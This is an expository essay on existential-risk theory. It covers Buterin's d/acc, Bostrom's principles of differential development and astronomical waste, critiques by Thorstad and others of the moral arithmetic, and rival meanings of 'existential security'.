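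He called his alternative "d/acc", a play on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technological progress in general. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he defined the aim as technology that shifts the balance from attack towards defence without giving more power to central authorities. He argued that the two goals support each other, because free societies do well when defence is easy, while easy attack leaves people with either constant danger or a strongman who offers to protect them.

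Buterin took the idea of speeding up protection but rejected Bostrom's more drastic remedies. His follow-up essay quotes Bostrom's "freedom tag" scenario as an example of the centralised control that Buterin wants to avoid. His first essay also left out half of the 2002 principle, the slowing of dangerous technology. He later acknowledged that it had offered no specific strategy for this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In the example above, the omitted half accounts for the difference between a total risk of 18 per cent and one of 10 per cent.

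Buterin had links to existential-risk studies. He thanked Nate Soares of MIRI and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, for comments on the first essay. But he used the reasoning in a political programme of his own, which is better evidence of uptake than a citation would be.

Others have since used the name. Buterin (2024) presented the idea in *The d/acc Vision* at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, where a one-day summit covered subjects from defence against disease to longevity. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, interviewed him and told listeners about a "def/acc" programme at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups.

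### Who pays for protection

Companies make products safer without much prompting when the danger is obvious and falls on the customer. Nielsen gives the example of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which never recovered from a series of early crashes. Other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. He thinks this "safety loop" works badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product. The harm from a pandemic or a rogue AI is of this kind, so markets will probably supply too little protection against it.

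Buterin's version makes the problem harder because he wants protective technology to be open, so that no company or government controls it, and open designs are difficult to sell. Some projects supported by his philanthropic fund, Balvi, have built businesses on open-source work, but he thinks others will need continuing support.

He has therefore worked on ways to distribute money without a central planner. In quadratic funding, a matching pool rewards a project more for having many donors than for having rich ones. Critics complain that this becomes a popularity contest. In his more recent scheme, "deep funding", jurors decide only which of two projects contributed more to a third. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000, which suggests that people are bad at judging absolute value. AI models then extend the jurors' answers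 to thousands of other comparisons. Neither scheme helps to decide whether a project is protective.

Governments also fund protective technology, though usually for reasons unrelated to Bostrom's principle. Safe Genes, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, has looked for ways to control, block and reverse gene editing. The National Security Agency and Google are among those working on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, which will eventually break nearly all the codes now in use. Sandberg calls the new encryption a clear example of differential development. It closely matches what the principle recommends, but any agency that keeps secrets would want it anyway.

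AI companies' restricted releases in 2026, such as Project Glasswing, are a similar case. They gave defenders access first but did not change the order in which technologies were invented. The companies drew on the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure, so the releases are weak evidence that Bostrom's principle had any influence.

Nielsen wrote in 2024 that funders were increasingly using the principle to make decisions. This worried him because he doubted that anyone had defined the principle well enough.

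### Telling protection from danger

Nielsen found that thoughtful people often disagree about which technologies are protective, and that each side considers the answer obvious. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might let a company or government influence what people think. Some climate researchers see geoengineering as a defence against warming, but Bostrom advised in a 2019 paper against developing any form that would let individuals drastically alter the climate. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike threatens another country with devastation in order to deter it from attacking.

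Bostrom's list of technologies to promote has the same problem. In 2002 it included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and work on superintelligence, which he suspects few people today would count as protective. He wonders whether such judgements simply follow the fears of the time, since around 2002 more people were worrying publicly about nanotechnology than about AI.

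Forecasters have also made embarrassing mistakes about individual inventions. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

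Sandberg replies that forecasts can be unreliable without being useless. Forecasting is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Forecasting is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects.

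Suppose a funder tries to shorten the 15-year gap by 5 years, but sometimes backs the wrong technology and lengthens it by 5. A success cuts the total risk from 26 to 18 per cent, and a mistake raises it to 33 per cent, so in principle she breaks even if she is right about half the time. But her mistakes may not be random. People who are enthusiastic about a technology are likely to see it as protective, and they are also the most likely to ask for money to develop it. Nielsen's advice to reassess each project regularly, using independent evaluators with different backgrounds, would help reduce this bias.

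Nielsen accepts that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. These reduce a known danger directly and are hard to use for anything else. Sandberg's conditions for success similarly favour simple technologies with a direct causal link to the problem. The principle is therefore most reliable for modest projects and least reliable for the transformative technologies whose order of development Bostrom most wanted to influence.

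### When defence helps the attacker

A technology can be purely defensive and still make an attack more likely. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, known as "Star Wars", would only have stopped incoming missiles. But many analysts argued that a country with a working shield would have less to fear from retaliation and so might be more willing to strike first. Similarly, a state that had secretly vaccinated its own people would find it safer to release a disease.

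Research on protection can also create danger directly, as when scientists modify a pathogen to design a vaccine against it. In the example above, research that cut the gap from 15 years to 5 would reduce the total risk as long as it did not push the yearly risk above about 6 per cent, three times the original figure. But this calculation requires an estimate of how much a project would shorten the gap, and researchers have an incentive to be optimistic about that.

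A safer approach is to favour protection that requires no dangerous research and gives nobody a reason to attack. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 of a disease that, twenty years earlier, might have been five times worse than Covid-19. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and cheap testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people put on masks when they hear the beep and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months. The story is not evidence of how well filters work, but filters can be installed without creating a pathogen or threatening another country.

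### Rivals who will not wait

Delaying a technology is harder than accelerating one because it usually needs other people's cooperation. Buterin argues that unless a government has totalitarian control, whoever cheats most on an agreement to slow down will get ahead. Slowing down can work for a while, as it has with the spread of nuclear weapons, but he does not think it can work forever.

Nielsen thinks this kind of argument undervalues imperfect bans. He compares them to the lock on his door, which would not stop a determined burglar but still leaves him better off. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power probably prevented or delayed some types of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, even though no law banned them. If so, commercial potential depends partly on public opinion, and Bostrom's premise that a profitable technology is nearly unstoppable is too strong.

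Sandberg's survey of past bans, none of which he considers watertight, helps show where delay is realistic. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle, and interest in such weapons appears to have stayed low. Bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in high demand. In the 1990s, the American government could not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad because code is so easy to copy.

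Advanced AI meets some of the conditions for a successful ban but not others. It is in great demand, but it depends on expensive chips, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for making them. Nielsen reports that in 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and that rivals might need well over a decade to copy ASML's technology.

The objection to d/acc that Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all the protection first, so somebody also has to slow the development of dangerous AI. Buterin first proposed legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut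 the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would apply to every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

Buterin prefers this to export controls, which are based on the assumption that only one side can be trusted. But his scheme would need the agreement of the governments competing most fiercely, and he describes it as a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

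Funders can support protective technologies without waiting for rivals. Sandberg observes that the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing when a project is good, because the project can go ahead if just one funder sees its value. But one mistaken funder can also pay for something dangerous, so this is a benefit only if funders can tell good projects from dangerous ones. Researchers also welcome new money far more readily than they accept a ban, though Sandberg expects opposition when the money for protection comes from someone else's budget.

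## Astronomical waste

Delaying a dangerous technology also postpones any good it might do. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated the loss from a delay if technology eventually allowed people to settle other star systems. The loss was enormous, but he concluded that a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, should still put safety before speed.

### The cost of delay

Stars are already giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom estimated how many lives this energy could sustain in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed the supercluster contains about ten trillion stars.

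His larger estimate assumes that computers could simulate human minds. Using technology that other writers had already outlined, he thought, the resources around one star could support 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The number of minds that could exist at once is therefore

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives a second, though dividing by the number of seconds in a century gives roughly 3 × 10²⁸. His smaller estimate excludes simulated minds and assumes that 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star. Each second of delay would then still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

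Lost lives count as lost value only if several premises hold. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom thought likely in a civilisation able to settle galaxies. A happy life must count for just as much when many other happy people exist, and for roughly as much in the distant future as today. The most controversial premise is that it is a loss if somebody who could have existed never does.

Others had already argued that the size of the future makes extinction uniquely bad. Sagan did so in 1983 with his estimate of future births. A year later the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end a history that might have hardly begun. Bostrom added the resources of space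 to the argument and compared the benefits of faster technological development with those of safer development.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom's figures are a stronger argument for making sure that humanity reaches the stars at all than for getting there quickly. They also support speed, since on his estimates arriving one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity.

Suppose settled space could support people for a billion years. Raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point then adds an expected 10 million years of settlement (1 per cent of a billion). Each year of delay loses at most one year of settlement, and less if settlement might never happen. The extra safety is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay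 is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". His rule of thumb for people acting for the impartial good, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. According to *Astronomical waste*, an online reference entry for effective altruists, writers typically use it for the loss that would result if humanity never settled space, rather than the loss from settling it late.

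### Whether possible people count

Some utilitarians hold a "person-affecting" view, on which people have duties to those who exist or will exist, but no duty to create more happy people. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms its victims, and the absence of later generations is not a further loss.

Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life in total. He put this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. By this measure, preventing extinction would be very important, but it would not outrank everything else.

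He also offered these utilitarians a reason to care about settling space. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people alive today will survive long enough to benefit, their expected gain could be astronomical. But speed then matters as well as safety, since people may die of old age while they wait. This argument is weaker than the main one because it assumes a breakthrough against ageing and that extra resources would keep improving a single life almost without limit.

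Public opinion on the question depends on how researchers ask it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a 2019 survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The results suggest that many people who reject Parfit's judgement have not been thinking about the distant future, though they can't show who is right.

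### Tiny chances of vast value

Even someone who counts possible people may hesitate to base decisions on very small probabilities. A one in 10²⁰ chance of securing a single century of Bostrom's simulated lives is worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than 100 million times the present population. Anyone who always maximises expected value should therefore sacrifice everyone now alive for that chance. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism.

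One solution is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be, so that no outcome is good enough to justify a serious sacrifice for a very small chance of achieving it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses the example of a future with 100 billion wonderfully happy people to show why a limit is appealing. Hardly anyone would exchange that future for a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better.

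But a limit has strange consequences. The value of a good deed today would depend on how happy ancient societies or distant aliens had been, because their happiness would already have counted toward the limit. And if suffering has no matching limit, a tiny chance of a universe full of misery could make humanity's survival bad on average.

Fanaticism is a stronger objection to a programme whose value depends on a small chance that humanity will last for a billion years than to one that would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Governments already pay to reduce people's risk of death by a hundredth of a percentage point.

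### Whether the safety would last

In 2013, Bostrom argued that if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objected that people who escape one danger still face the next. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, existential risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. If it stayed at 20 per cent, people who survived this century could expect about four more centuries on average, compared with the ten million in a billion years. High risk therefore shortens the expected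 future and weakens the argument from future lives, unless the danger soon passes.

Toby Ord argued on the forum page for *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that there only has to be some chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that risk later falls to a very low level. A programme does not have to make the whole future safe itself. He thought the real chance was much higher than 1 in 1 million. Risks that low occur in nature, since the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years.

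Ord is right that one generation need not do all the work, but the size of that chance matters a lot. If it is one in a million, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would save an average of 100 lives in those long futures instead of 100 million. A reduction of one percentage point would still save 100 million. The nautilus is also a doubtful comparison, because it is a rare survivor and does not invent weapons.

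Ord agreed with Thorstad that risk has to fall and then stay low, a condition Ord calls existential security. He also conceded that much of the value in estimates like these comes from a few extremely long futures, which might be a reason not to compare policies by their averages. The dispute over the numbers therefore raises the problem of fanaticism again.

### Whether survival is the right target

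"Beyond Existential Risk" accepts that the long-run future matters most but rejects maxipok. In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A world government would remove that risk but permanently make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control.

If a free future is worth 100, the world without the government is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 on average, and the world with it is worth 95. The government adds 1 by preventing extinction but subtracts 5 by making the future less valuable. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

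Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls "Dichotomy". Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously between good and bad. But he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Different groups might also divide space between them, with some using their shares well and others badly, so that the future as a whole would be neither excellent nor almost worthless.

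The main question is whether anything short of catastrophe can have permanent effects. If later generations could repair the damage from the world government within a thousand years, the loss would be trivial compared with a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The paper argues that some decisions made this century, such as who controls advanced AI and who owns resources in space, could become effectively permanent. If so, people concerned with the distant future have reason to work on those decisions as well as on survival.

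### Biosecurity with and without future lives

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of extinction from disease. They considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to international standards. They assumed that this would reduce the extinction risk by 1 per cent of its existing level, and that extinction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁶ years of life, roughly a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years.

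They had no good figure for the risk, so they used three rough ones. The first came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference. The second combined estimates of the chance that research on dangerous pathogens would start a pandemic with an assumption that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential. The third was extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks.

The table shows the cost of saving one year of life. For the middle column of costs, Thorstad assumed that existential risk from all sources is 20 per cent a century and that the programme lowers the biological part of that risk only in this century. He misprinted the lowest survey estimate as 0.5 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent, so the table gives $10,000 instead of his $1,000.

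| Source of the risk estimate | Extinction risk per century | All future lives counted | Thorstad's version | Future discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Wars and attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

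Rich countries typically consider health care good value at under $100,000 for a year of healthy life. When all future lives are counted, the programme easily passes that test on every estimate. With discounting, it passes only on the survey estimate, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call subjective and probably unreliable. Thorstad uses a stricter test, the roughly $100 that the best global health charities spend to save a year of life, and his version fails it on all three estimates.

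Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that preventing extinction was better value than preventing small biological attacks, even with discounting. On their figures, the same programme would cost at least $250,000 for each year of life it saved from attacks that kill up to 100,000 people. This comparison supports focusing a biosecurity budget on the worst pandemics, but it does not show that the budget should grow at the expense of ordinary health care.

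### The case from present lives

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing global catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a risk of about 17 per cent over a century, or 1.85 per cent over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

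They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on measures such as prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, AI safety research and nuclear diplomacy. They expect this to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

American agencies value a reduction in the risk of death by what people will pay for it. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death, the group would pay $7 million to save one life on average. Shulman and Thornley use that figure, the lowest in the US Department of Transportation's range.

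1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the programme cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves an average of 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

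Americans alive today would receive about 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The reduction in risk is the weakest figure because it is a judgement without direct evidence. But the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or one-thirtieth of the estimated risk for the decade. If the true risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove a third of it to break even, which seems much harder. The case for the pandemic measures is more secure because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth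 $32 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley also think that Bostrom's argument could justify policies that voters in a democracy would reject, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. They expect policies chosen by ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as policies based on Bostrom's argument, because the best measures would pass the test anyway and there would be less risk left for each further measure to remove. This is plausible for vaccines and AI safety, but less so for refuges that would save few people now alive but might allow civilisation to recover.

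### Why official analysis leaves out distant generations

Official analysis gives people in the distant future little weight, partly because it starts from what living citizens would pay and partly because it discounts later benefits. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 article reporting that the US Environmental Protection Agency used discount rates of 2 and 3 per cent a year, while the White House's regulatory office told agencies to use 3 and 7 per cent.

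One reason for discounting future benefits is that money can be invested instead. A dollar invested at 3 per cent a year becomes about $19 in a century, so spending it now on a benefit a century away means giving up about $19 then. The other reason is that people prefer to have good things sooner.

Both reasons make sense for a bridge or a power station but are less convincing over thousands of years. No government can count on an investment lasting that long, and one person's impatience is a poor reason to value somebody else's life less. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that most philosophers who have studied the question in depth reject treating future generations as inherently less valuable.

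Small rates have large effects over such periods. At 3 per cent a year, a life saved in 500 years counts for less than a two-millionth of a life saved today. At that rate, an endless future with a constant population would be worth about 33 years of the present. Bostrom wrote that his conclusion would hold under "some degree" of discounting, but it would not hold under constant rates like these. Even at 1 per cent a year, his 10³⁸ lives, lived 10,000 years from now, would together count for less than one present life.

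### Strong uptake in philosophy, little in government

The argument spread through moral philosophy as part of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In 2021 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids had cost 14 cents for each life saved, almost all of them future lives. Critics have also taken the reasoning seriously. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) appeared in the journal *Ethics* and sets out Thorstad's objections, and his working paper accepts for the sake of argument that possible people count. But much of this debate took place among colleagues. Thorstad wrote the working paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Thornley was also at Oxford.

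Governments have heard the argument without adopting it. Snyder-Beattie was scheduled to present the biosecurity estimates at a side event during a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in December 2017, according to its agenda (Future of Humanity Institute, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk*, 2017). He and Millett, who chaired the session, both worked for the institute, so the event was the institute's outreach. RAND explained the argument to American officials alongside objections to it. The UN's Declaration on Future Generations reflects a concern much older than Bostrom's paper.

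Shulman and Thornley suggest a more modest way to include future people in official analysis, by counting what living citizens would pay on their behalf. The US Justice Department has done something similar for disabled people, by considering what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

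## Existential security

Ord and Thorstad agree that preventing a catastrophe this century is worth much more if humanity later reaches existential security. Ord defined this condition in *The Precipice* (2020) as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", according to the forum post *What is existential security*. A permanent tyranny is also an existential catastrophe, so a world that accepted one to avoid extinction would not be secure.

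Existential security is the first of three phases in Ord's proposed strategy for humanity. Reaching it involves "preserving" humanity's potential by dealing with the most urgent dangers, and "protecting" that potential with institutions and habits that keep later dangers small. In the second phase, the "long reflection", people would take as long as they needed to work out what to do with the future. They would act on the answer only in the third phase.

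The sequence lets people put off the hardest questions. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice*, Ord said that nobody has to discover the fundamental nature of goodness now, as long as humanity avoids futures that are clearly among the worst. For example, he would leave it to later generations to decide whether humans should turn into something very different, as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. The philosopher William MacAskill, who spoke of "existential security" in a podcast two years before Ord's book, has imagined a reflection lasting tens of thousands of years, which is a short delay if the future could last for billions.

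### The arithmetic of lasting survival

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If it stayed at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or 16 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever would be zero.

More generally, if the risks in successive centuries are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, each being the risk for people who have survived until then, the chance of surviving them all is

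(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

If rₙ is the risk of extinction in century n, the chance of surviving for ever is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…. As long as no century's risk is 100 per cent, this product stays above zero only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. When r is small, 1 − r is close to e⁻ʳ, so the product depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks. If the risk starts at one in six and halves every century, the sum is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + … = 1/3, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 70 per cent.

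| Risk per century | Survives 10 centuries | Survives a million centuries | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1/6 | 16% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 1/6, then 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 … | 60% | 9% | 0% |
| Starts at 1/6, falls by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| Starts at 1/6, halves each century | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% | 90% |

The second row shows that a falling risk is not always enough. The risk falls every century, but so slowly that the sum of the risks grows without limit, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is zero. *What is existential security* treats an indefinite downward trend as sufficient, which is slightly too generous. In the last row, which is Ord's own example, the same rate of improvement helps far less when the risk starts at one in six, because most of the danger comes in the first few centuries.

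Ord describes the total as a "risk budget" that humanity has to spread over its whole future. In the halving case, the first century uses up half of it.

A constant annual risk can be acceptable if the future is finite. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of one in 100 trillion a year until the last stars die in a trillion years, which adds up to about 1 per cent. Such a risk can fit the definition in the EA Forum's *Existential security*, "a stable state of negligible existential risk", but only if "negligible" means far smaller than any figure that officials work with.

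Nobody knows which row of the table describes humanity's situation. Someone who thinks a constant risk and a halving risk are equally likely should put the chance of lasting survival at 35 per cent, the average of zero and 70. Doubt about whether security is reachable lowers the estimate proportionally, but not to zero.

Ord gives two reasons to think that risk could keep falling without ever-greater effort. Some actions, such as building institutions to manage risk, reduce it for many centuries at once, and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he describes asteroids as a danger that humanity has handled fairly well. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of those between 1 and 10 km across, and they believe they have found all the larger ones. None of the known asteroids is due to hit the Earth in the next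 hundred years. Engineered diseases are less predictable, because nobody can calculate a century ahead what people will make in laboratories.

### The time of perils

Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover how to make world-altering technology. In his account, some learn to limit its use and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The claim that humanity is in such a period, with high risk now and low risk later, is now called the time of perils hypothesis.

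Thorstad examines it in *High risk, low reward*, which developed from his working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He starts with a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value and the same risk. There, halving the risk in the present century is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1. The first reduction lowers the chance of catastrophe more, but the higher risk in later centuries shortens the expected future it protects.

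A time of perils changes the result, because people who survive it can expect a long future. Thorstad supposes that the risk is 20 per cent a century during the perilous period and that some action cuts it by a tenth, to 18 per cent, in the first century only. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 per cent a century, the action is worth 160 centuries of life at today's value. The value falls to 27 centuries if the period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty, because humanity then has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the period. The later risk matters just as much. If it is 1 per cent a century after a two-century period, the action is worth 1.6 centuries instead of 160.

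Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

Even a constant extinction risk of 0.01 per cent per century falls short of existential security as Ord describes it, since humanity would last about a million years on average. If risk kept falling fast enough, the future would be worth far more than in Thorstad's model. But this assumes more than a drop to a low, constant risk, and Thorstad already doubts that such a drop will happen. He considers three reasons to expect the perils to end.

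Humanity might reach existential security by becoming wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire "civilisational virtues" such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. He argues that uniting all countries could make a government care at most about twenty times as much about extinction, since the largest countries already contain a substantial share of the world's people. This underestimates the benefit of unity, because the danger in an arms race comes from rivalry and a single government would have no rivals, though it would bring other dangers.

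Another reason comes from an economic model that Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they shift resources towards safety. The risk therefore rises at first, then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the main dangers come from new technology, not from consumption. Research on safety can also be risky, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others.

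Sagan favored settling other planets, because a single disaster is less likely to destroy people on several planets. That would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 per century, less than a thousandth of his estimate for total existential risk. A hostile superintelligence or a group able to release an engineered disease could probably reach Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for many millennia. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disputes Thorstad's treatment of space but shares his worry that risks are multiplying, and thinks humanity needs "a real game-changer".

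Thorstad's objections show that nobody has made a good case for a short time of perils followed by very low risk, but not that this scenario is improbable. He also sets aside the important possibility that advanced AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk.

### Whether lasting safety needs lasting control

Bostrom's global policing would be one route to safety, but any system that protects humanity indefinitely must also avoid causing an existential catastrophe itself. Suppose a world authority eliminated every other existential risk but had a 1 per cent chance each century of becoming a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. The chance of avoiding such a tyranny for a hundred centuries would be 37 per cent. The risk from the authority is part of total existential risk and would also have to keep falling.

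The order of Ord's phases also poses a problem. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create either is the kind of question that the long reflection is supposed to settle first.

Nuclear war may be a poor example, because Ord estimates its existential risk at only about one in 1,000 over the next century. If that were the only danger and it stayed constant, humanity would last 1,000 centuries on average, which would leave time to reflect before deciding on a world government. The objection is more serious for AI and engineered pandemics, which worry Ord most. Stocker suggests that these risks might also require political changes, and on Ord's figures those changes can't be delayed.

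The reflection might never end. Robin Hanson worries that people would get used to a static world of moral discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change. Bostrom's original list of existential disasters includes humanity's technology stalling for good, so an endless reflection could itself be an existential disaster. A fixed end date would reduce this danger, but it would defeat the purpose if people had not found an answer by then.

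*Democratising Risk* raises the broader concern of "response risk", that researchers in the field could recommend measures that do more harm than good. It calls for more democratic judgement about proposed measures, which would help with decisions that people can later reverse. But a democratic vote to create an institution that nobody could abolish would still bind everyone born afterwards.

### Three meanings of one phrase

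Sixteen years before *The Precipice*, sociologists were using "existential security" to mean people's confidence that they will survive. In *Comparing Secularization Worldwide*, a chapter of *Sacred and Secular*, Norris and Inglehart (2004) argue that this confidence grows when everyone has schooling, basic health care, enough food, clean water and a safety net. They add that people who feel safe have less need of the reassurance religion offers. National wealth is not enough, since a country may earn a lot from oil while many of its people stay poor.

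This kind of security can rise while existential security in Ord's sense falls. People in a prosperous welfare state may take their survival for granted while laboratories elsewhere make engineered pandemics more likely. The sociologists' theory has its own research literature. In a review of it, Molteni distinguishes economic from existential insecurity, neither of which concerns human extinction.

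The third meaning appeared in the journal *Global Policy* shortly after Ord's book. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposes a framework for security policy that "puts the survival of humanity at its core". National security protects the state, and human security protects people. Sears thinks that neither deals well with man-made threats to civilisation, and that a focus on national security could make these threats worse. He and Ord worry about many of the same dangers, but Ord uses the term for a condition that humanity might reach, while Sears uses it for a way of making policy that governments could adopt long before humanity reached that condition.

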